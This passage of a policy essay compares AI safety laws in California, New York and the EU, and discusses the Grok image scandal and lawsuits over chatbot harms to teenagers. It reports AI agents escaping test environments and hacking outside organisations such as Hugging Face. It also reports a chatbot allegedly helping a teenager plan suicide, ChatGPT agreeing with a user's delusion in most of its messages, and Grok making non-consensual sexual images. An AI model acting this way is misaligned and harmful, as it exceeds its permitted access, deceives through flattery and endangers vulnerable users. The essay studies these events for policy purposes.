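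| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Required, with tests detailed enough to repeat | Required, content up to the company | Required | Required |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
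| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both states considered bans on release but ended up with laws centred on what leading companies already published. Company practice may have made such laws easier to agree on. But Hochul also had a finished Californian law to copy, and companies operating in both states had an interest in matching rules.

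New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so the first disputes over compliance concerned California's. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its wording was ambiguous. SB 53 made the alleged failure to follow the framework a legal matter, but OpenAI had written the disputed wording itself.

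### Do testing laws slow innovation?

The most prominent argument against SB 1047 was about innovation. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead in technology. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Their combined argument is that required testing costs smaller firms more relative to their size, and that the expense will slow AI work or drive it elsewhere.

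Testing costs money because it requires specialists, computing power and senior staff time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimated the cost of compliance in their letters about SB 1047, and they reached different conclusions. Anthropic, which already had a safety framework in use, called the likely burden feasible.

Besides the cost of the tests, a company might fear legal liability. Under SB 1047, it would have had to worry about what a court would consider reasonable care and about a penalty that grew with the cost of its model. OpenAI said the bill created an uncertain legal environment, according to ThePrint. A company could run excellent tests cheaply and still face this uncertainty. SB 53 creates much less uncertainty because the state mainly has to check whether a company published its documents, reported incidents, told the truth and followed its own framework.

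Whether compliance burdens smaller firms more depends on the law's thresholds. Suppose full compliance with SB 53 costs $5 million a year (an invented figure). That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $50 million. But the law's revenue threshold spares the smaller company most of this cost, and a startup that has never trained a frontier model pays nothing.

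A regulatory threshold may discourage firms from growing past it. The best measured evidence comes from labour regulation rather than AI regulation. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied French firms, which face many additional labour rules once they have 50 employees. An innovation that makes a firm grow can push it over the threshold, so firms just below it have less reason to innovate.

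They found that the share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just below that size also increase their innovation less when demand grows. Using a model fitted to these data, they estimated that the rules acted like a tax of roughly 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by a little over 5%. Most of the lost innovation was in small improvements, and the rules had little effect on radical inventions.

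This is good evidence that a fixed threshold can discourage innovation, even among firms that the rules do not yet cover. But the 5% figure is not a good estimate for AI testing laws. France has many firms with nearly 50 employees, whereas very few companies train frontier models while earning just under $500 million. Such a company would also gain so much from a better model that a $5 million compliance bill would be unlikely to stop it from building one. A much lower threshold, or duties as heavy as those in SB 1047, could have a larger effect.

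Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that today's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so a fixed threshold for models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 does some of both. It also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

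Business groups objected that the revenue threshold exempts small developers. They quoted the governor's experts, who had warned that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The objection is reasonable, since a law that exempts small developers will miss some dangerous models, but covering them would impose the same costs cited in the innovation argument.

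The last part of the argument is that companies will move their work or slow it down. OpenAI quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Moving might not help them much, since SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where a company has its headquarters. A company that withheld a model from California would give up a very large market to avoid writing reports that most leading companies write anyway.

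Companies kept releasing frontier models every few months after SB 53 took effect, so the law probably didn't cause a large slowdown. A small one could easily go unnoticed, because there is no similar industry exempt from the law to compare with. We can also infer little from these releases about what SB 1047 would have done, since companies never had to comply with it.

### If companies already run the tests

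Supporters reply that codifying existing tests adds little cost for companies that already run them. If a company spends $5 million a year on a framework and its reports, and the law requires $5.2 million worth of work, the company would pay only $200,000 more. A rival that does none of this work would pay the full $5.2 million. Supporters call this a level playing field because the companies that do the least face the largest added cost. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

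This reply is strong for SB 53 but weaker for SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and tests that outsiders could repeat, more than most companies did. It also leaves out that a company testing voluntarily can drop a test when money is short or a rival is gaining on it. A law that removes this option burdens the company even if its spending doesn't change, though preventing companies from dropping tests is one of the reasons to have the law.

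Opponents can answer that writing today's methods into law would freeze them while they are still immature. Anthropic itself made this objection in July 2024, when it compared safety protocols to "wet clay" and warned against locking the industry into poor practices. For example, it said SB 1047 would have required a detailed testing procedure before training began, even though training can take months and a company may not know at the start which tests it will need.

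Anthropic's later plan to drop its DNA-design test supports the worry, because a law that named the test might have kept companies running it for years.

SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it doesn't specify any tests. A company can replace a test with a better or a weaker one, as long as it updates its framework and explains any major change. Legislators had to choose between a law that might keep poor tests in place and a more flexible one that could not require good tests, and in 2025 both states chose the more flexible option.

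If a company can be penalized for breaking its safety framework, its lawyers have a reason to make the framework vague. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a few ambiguous words, and a cautious company might respond by promising less in its next framework. In that case, laws that make the public record more binding could also make it less informative.

### Washington tries to override the states

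Opponents also tried to block state AI laws all at once through federal preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

If the ban had passed, frontier companies would have faced hardly any rules in the United States beyond their own promises, because Congress had no testing law to replace the states' laws. The vote suggests that senators were unwilling to leave AI to the industry, but it is weak evidence of their views on frontier testing, because senators in both parties were also worried about the ban's effect on state laws covering matters such as children's online safety and the copying of musicians' voices.

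Supporters of preemption failed to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered too burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify them and consider withholding some broadband money from the states concerned. He also called for a proposed federal law that would override them.

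A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on courts, Congress and how much states feared losing money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The federal threat may have been one more reason to bring the act closer to California's law, but companies were also lobbying for that change.

The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, and in March the White House asked Congress for a law to override burdensome state rules. Federal bills on frontier models, including the Frontier Act, followed that summer. SB 53 remained in force.

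Under SB 53, if the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, the state can let companies comply with those instead. For incident reports, this could give OpenAI the single national approach it asked for in 2024.

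## The European Union: company practice as the raw material of binding rules

California and New York turned what leading AI companies already did into law. The European Union instead first made safety testing a legal duty for developers of the most capable models, then asked a group of experts to work out, with the companies' help, how developers could fulfil it.

### Three governments propose codes instead of duties

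The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated AI by its use. It set strict rules for risky uses, such as sorting job applications, and few or none for harmless ones. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and the model behind it could be used for almost anything. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of such models, then usually called foundation models. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts.

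France, Germany and Italy objected that November. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the rules would have bound any company, large or small, that chose to sign up, with no penalties at first. Developers would also have had to write model cards describing their models.

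The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, so the law should regulate the applications. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported that they also opposed "untested norms". Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) describes the codes as an interim measure. The governments also had an industrial interest, since Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building foundation models and wanted lighter rules.

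The first argument is weak for the dangers that companies test frontier models for. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a small firm that builds a product on it can do little about that. The second was much stronger at the time, because Anthropic had published the first safety framework only two months earlier and nobody knew how well frameworks worked. Meta later made nearly the same complaint about California's SB 1047. In both disputes, opponents of binding rules pointed to how immature testing was rather than how well companies were doing it.

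Parliament held out for binding duties, and AI experts warned the German government that an Act without foundation models would be a failure. In December 2023, the negotiators agreed that all developers of general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data, and that developers of models with "systemic risk" would have heavier ones. The three governments had wanted codes instead of legal duties. The final Act kept the codes, but as a way for a company to show that it has met its legal duties.

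### Four short duties

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
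- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as time for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards.

The Act sets out four duties but does not specify which tests developers must run, how much testing is enough, or how much risk is too much.

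### What the code did with the companies' frameworks

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in these details. Independent experts led the drafting over nine months, with feedback from AI companies, civil society and other experts. The code covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, even if the companies are based elsewhere, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The most relevant of its three chapters here is the one on safety and security, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text.

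A company that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. For each new model, it works out what could go wrong, tests for it, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision.

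Most of this resembles frontier companies' own safety frameworks. The table compares five parts of the chapter with what companies were doing voluntarily.

| Subject | Company practice | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | Nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared set capability thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached, with a safety margin |
| Going ahead | Eight of the twelve had conditions for halting development | Develop, release or use a model only if its risk is acceptable |
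| Outside testers | Companies invited them and set the terms | An adequate number of independent evaluators, with free access |
| Report on a model | A public system card, with the contents up to the company | A detailed report to the AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| Serious incidents | Companies disclosed them when they chose | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

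The code keeps the tiers and the company's freedom to set them, but the company must now justify its choice to a regulator and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The code also adds a safety margin. Suppose, hypothetically, that a dangerous tier starts at a score of 70 and the company thinks its testers may have missed up to 10 points of the model's ability. A model that scores 62 should then count as having reached the tier.

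OpenAI's framework makes an exception for when rivals are less careful, but the EU rule on going ahead with a model does not. Anthropic has dropped its own commitment to pause, but as a signatory it still commits not to go ahead with a model whose risk is unacceptable. How much this restrains either company depends on how that company defines acceptable risk. A determined company could probably include its rivals' behaviour in the definition, but it would then have to defend that definition to the AI Office.

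The rules on outside testers go furthest beyond normal practice. After release, a company has to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, so they can see what the model can do. It can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators for their findings, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. A company that used no outside evaluator before release has to explain why.

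The code requires companies to report mainly to the AI Office rather than to the public. The report must contain every test result relevant to the risks, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This makes it much harder for a company to make its results look better than they are than it would be in a system card. If Boeing had been required to give the aviation regulator a report like this and had written it honestly, the regulator would have seen its worst simulator result. But outsiders may see only a summary, so the code does less than a good system card to inform researchers, journalists and legislators elsewhere.

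### Who signed, and why Meta did not

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose interests had motivated the 2023 proposal, also signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter. It said that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign any of the code, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and included measures going far beyond the Act.

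Meta's second objection is at least partly right. The four duties in the Act do not mention free access for evaluators or a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. But refusing the code did not release Meta from those duties, though it would have if the three governments had got what they wanted.

These reactions are some evidence against the conjecture that voluntary testing makes it harder to pass rules well beyond current practice. The code went beyond what most companies did, and nearly all the leading ones accepted it. But they chose in unusual circumstances, because the binding law already existed and companies that rejected the code would have had to prove compliance in some other way.

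### What a signature changes

Companies that sign get easier supervision. The European Commission promised them a smaller administrative burden and more legal certainty, and its *General FAQ* adds "increased trust", on the grounds that signatories are open about how they comply.

The AI Office can check whether a signatory follows the code. A company that has not signed has to explain how its own methods satisfy the law, and the Office has to judge whether they do. According to the Commission's guidelines, these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made under the code.

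This is a limited legal reward for documented testing. Everyone has the same duties, so signing makes the law easier to satisfy but no less strict. The reward also comes from promising to test and report in a particular way, so a company that tested very well but declined to sign would not automatically get it.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, but a developer does not need its permission to release one.

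The Office had few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit. They also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years unless the Commission raised it or found another test.

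The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the Office now expected companies to have signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters another way. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

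She also said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. She did not name them, but if they were signatories with good records, they were receiving the reward the code offers.

The first real dispute followed incidents over the summer in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. One of OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and still sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Around the same time, Virkkunen urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

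The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had also failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May, which involved RubyGems, a service for sharing software (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Under a voluntary scheme, this failure would have embarrassed the company at most.

Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

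It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out to her that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and that there is no clear agreement on how the Office's powers apply before then.

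The code is clearer than the law for companies that have signed it. They have agreed to manage risks during development too, and to report cyberattacks involving their models within five days. A company's voluntary signature may therefore matter most where the binding law is vague. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies are keeping these commitments.

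The incidents became known partly because the companies published accounts of them. If a candid account leads to an investigation, other companies may write less candid ones. To limit this, the code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company's lawyers might not be very reassured when the company could be fined 3% of its turnover.

### The simplification package left frontier models alone

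While the frontier duties were coming into force, the EU was loosening other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package, known as the omnibus, which became law in 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

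The package also added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which had become a European issue because of the chatbot Grok. It did not delay the systemic-risk duties or the Commission's power to enforce them.

The delays happened partly because the technical standards for high-risk uses were late. Virkkunen had earlier opposed postponing the Act, while stressing that standards had to be ready and national authorities in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. The code for frontier models was ready three weeks before the duties began. Its drafters could start from existing frameworks, system cards and tests, and without these they probably could not have written about 40 pages of workable detail in nine months.

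This is decent evidence that company testing made it possible to launch the European rules on the date the law had set. It is not conclusive, because the high-risk rules also cover a great many firms and rely on authorities in every member state, which made them harder to launch. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 states had told the Commission about the contact point they should have set up by August 2025, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

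### Did testing make the European rules lighter?

Company testing probably did not determine whether Europe would regulate frontier models. The European Parliament voted for binding duties in June 2023. Some test results were already public by then, including those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, but no company published a safety framework until three months later.

The rules became lighter after that vote, when the final Act kept the heavier duties only for a small group of models. The pressure to lighten them came from governments worried about untested rules and about their own AI companies. No government seems to have argued that the companies were testing well enough to make a law unnecessary.

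The strongest argument that company practice softened the rules is that the code lets each company set its own danger levels, as its voluntary framework did. In remarks quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Virkkunen recommended the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", a description that also fits critics' complaints about industry influence. But regulators in 2025 had no agreed score at which a model becomes too dangerous, so the drafters might well have left the levels open, or produced something vaguer, even if companies had never written frameworks.

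The code also ties future strictness to company practice. Signatories must keep their frameworks and tests at least "state-of-the-art", so when one company develops a better test, the AI Office can ask the others why they are not using it. This gives a company with a strong testing team a way to raise its rivals' costs, much as in Denicolò's model. It also gives every company a reason not to adopt expensive tests voluntarily, since those tests may then be required of all of them.

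## Grok's sexualised images and chatbots used by minors: when safeguards fail in public

The European code mostly concerns dangers that few people have experienced, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, but two failures have affected ordinary users. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. By then several families had sued chatbot companies after their teenage children killed themselves.

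New rules followed these episodes, as we would expect if weak self-governance provokes heavier regulation. But both episodes involved poor safeguards and victims whom legislators could name, and either factor could explain the laws.

### What xAI had tested

By late 2025 xAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, had published a safety framework and several model cards. The framework concentrated on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, not on what people might do with an image editor. The company's rules for users banned pornographic pictures of real people, but its image tool had a "spicy" setting. In August 2025 a reporter at The Verge found that the tool produced topless images of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. xAI had this public warning almost five months before the wave of sexualised images.

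The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December, according to Computer Weekly. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those appeared to show women. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, said Grok had also made sexualised images of children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

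X first blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk said the British government wanted to suppress free speech. X then limited image generation on its network to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it said Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

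The restrictions arrived in about two weeks, so they were probably not very hard to build, but they didn't fully work. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

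Two laws already required X to consider such risks in advance. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The European Commission is asking whether X carried out and submitted a specific assessment of Grok before deploying it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. A regulator would expect a risk assessment to include safety test results, although the assessment is not itself a test.

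### New laws, old laws and laws already on the way

The first official responses used powers that governments already had. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines imposed the heaviest penalty by blocking Grok in January, but lifted the blocks within weeks after the company gave assurances.

Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to block a service. When X announced new restrictions three days later, Ofcom (2026) called them "a welcome development" but kept the case open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that nine months later Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had made no findings against X. It had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified users see some pornography.

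The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, predates the Grok images by more than three years.

The table separates these cases from new law, and from measures that governments had begun before the scandal.

| Measure | Before the Grok images | Afterwards | Who it covers |
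|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation | Law already in force | Opened in January, unfinished in October | X |
| British offence of making intimate images without consent | Parliament passed it in 2025 | In force from February 2026 | People who make or request the images |
| British ban on "nudification" tools | Ministers announced it in December 2025 | Ministers confirmed the plan | Makers of such tools |
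| British illegal-content duties for all chatbots | Not yet promised | Ministers promised them in February 2026 | All chatbot providers |
| European Commission's investigation | Law already in force | Opened in January | X |
| EU ban on AI systems that make such images | Absent from the Commission's November 2025 draft | Became law in 2026 | All providers |
| US duty to remove such images within 48 hours | President Trump signed it in May 2025 | In force from May 2026 | Social platforms |
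| US right for victims to sue | The Senate passed a version in 2024 | The Senate passed it again in January 2026 | People who make or share the images |
| Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Governments already had the power | Lifted within weeks | Grok |

The EU ban is the best evidence that the scandal led to a stricter rule, because legislators added it to a simplification package meant to lighten the AI Act. The version the European Parliament backed in March 2026 would exempt systems with effective safeguards against making these images, so a competitor of Grok that already blocked them would have had little to change.

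In Britain the scandal mostly sped up measures that were already under way. Parliament had already made creating the images an offence, and ministers only had to bring the law into force. They had also announced the ban on nudification tools before the wave of images began. Burton notes doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether that ban would cover a general-purpose system like Grok.

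The promise to cover all chatbots was newer. The Online Safety Act applied to Grok mainly because users could share its images on X, and a chatbot used privately might have fallen outside the Act. Closing that gap puts duties on companies that had nothing to do with the images. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology firms in general that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom had first consulted on some of these measures in mid-2025, so the scandal can't be the only cause of them.

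There is less evidence that the Grok images made American regulation stricter. The law already required platforms to remove such images, and the Senate had already passed a bill letting victims sue, though the bill stalled in the House in 2024. California's attorney general used existing law to open an investigation of xAI and order it to stop.

### Two teenagers and a document from Meta

The first widely reported death was that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from leaving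 a sign that might have led someone to stop him.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test made up of single dangerous questions would easily miss this. The company published better measurements in October 2025, after the lawsuit was filed. It estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

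In August 2025, between the two lawsuits, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that told staff what its chatbots could say, including that they could hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and removed those passages. Eleven days after the report, 44 state attorneys general sent a warning letter to AI companies. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) lists twelve recipients, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as Meta.

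### The laws and inquiries that followed

State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, after Setzer's death but before the Raines' lawsuit and the Reuters report. Governor Newsom signed it in October. The law covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs, and excludes customer-service and similar bots.

A company that offers such a chatbot must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and publish it. If it knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027 it must report each year to the state's suicide prevention office. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

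SB 243 sits on the lower two rungs of the ladder of duties because it requires a published policy and reports but no audit or permission. Companies were already doing some of what it requires. OpenAI, for example, had added break reminders in August 2025. Legislators also removed a ban on reward techniques that encourage heavy use, and some child-safety groups then dropped their support. The bill's strongest provision is a private right to sue, which has no equivalent in SB 53.

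Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He worried that it could amount to a complete ban on minors using them. So even after two deaths and the Meta document, California enacted the bill closer to what companies were doing and rejected the one that went well beyond it. This fits the conjecture drawn from the environmental experiments, although Newsom's stated reason did not concern how well companies were behaving.

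In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots for harm to children. Garcia and Raine's father testified in the Senate days later. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step that went further than any law then required.

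Child safety was also unusually protected from the push for federal preemption. The White House wanted fewer AI rules, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 attacked state AI laws. But the order told officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children.

### How a safety claim becomes evidence

American states can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and a company's own statements help prove deception. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Its complaint opens with OpenAI's web page for parents, followed by the words "Not so." It quotes another page where OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", reproduces posts promoting ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers, and then describes the deaths.

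The complaint also cites OpenAI's rushed week of GPT-4o tests. Florida alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, and that the team responsible later described the process as "squeezed", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. OpenAI may answer these allegations in court, but the rushed testing, which had only embarrassed the company in 2024, has become part of a legal claim.

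Much of Florida's other evidence comes from outside tests. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and, after a brief warning, received personal plans for drug use and extreme dieting. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the chat logs of a man who came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery, and found that ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of its messages. Almost anyone with an account can run this kind of test, whereas few people can run a virology test. Companies therefore have much less control over the public record of how their chatbots treat lonely teenagers.

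Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also accuse it of releasing one model after another without enough testing. As evidence of a façade, they cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research and the age ratings it claimed for its app.

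Arizona's complaint shows that saying less about safety would protect a company only partly. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes five groups of allegations in the complaint. One concerns false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight, and a company that had made no such statements would have little to answer for on that claim. Another is that it is unfair to sell a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing, whatever the company said about it. Arkansas also alleges negligence and defective design. A company that kept quiet about its tests would also have less evidence to show a jury that it had been careful.

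Honestly documenting a weakness could make deception harder to prove, because the company disclosed the problem, but make negligence easier to prove in the same trial, because the company knew about it. For lawyers, the safest document may be one that describes a problem together with its fix. It is reasonable to want this from a system card, provided companies keep looking for problems they can't yet fix.

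California took a similar approach when it sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring misled the public and that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

### Whether careful rivals escaped

Lawsuits and investigations targeted individual firms, but the resulting statutes generally covered a type of product, and the attorneys general sent letters to much of the industry. How far a careful company escaped the consequences therefore depends on which of these actions matters most to it.

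The August 2025 letter relied on a document from Meta but went to almost all the major AI companies, including Anthropic, whose terms did not allow under-18s to use its Claude app. A second bipartisan letter that December, described in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025), also went to several major companies. The FTC's 2025 orders were more selective and left out Anthropic and Microsoft. This could be because the two companies behaved better, but it could just as easily be because fewer children used their products.

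Under SB 243, a careful company has the same duties as a careless one but has less to do to comply. A company that already has a procedure for suicidal users mainly has to publish it and file a report. The European image ban works in much the same way. Both laws formally tighten the rules for every company, but in practice they demand more of the firms with the weakest safeguards.

The suits against OpenAI are harder to explain as punishment for having the worst safeguards. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months before the eight states sued. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its protections for younger users were ones "many other AI products lack". OpenAI had also scored highest of the sixteen companies in the 2025 study of the White House commitments.

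According to the complaints described in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market. A service with so many users will probably produce more tragedies than a small rival with the same safeguards, and it can pay larger penalties. Politics may also have mattered, since seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Zweifel-Keegan sees the suits as part of a trend of Republican attorneys general suing technology platforms, especially over children.

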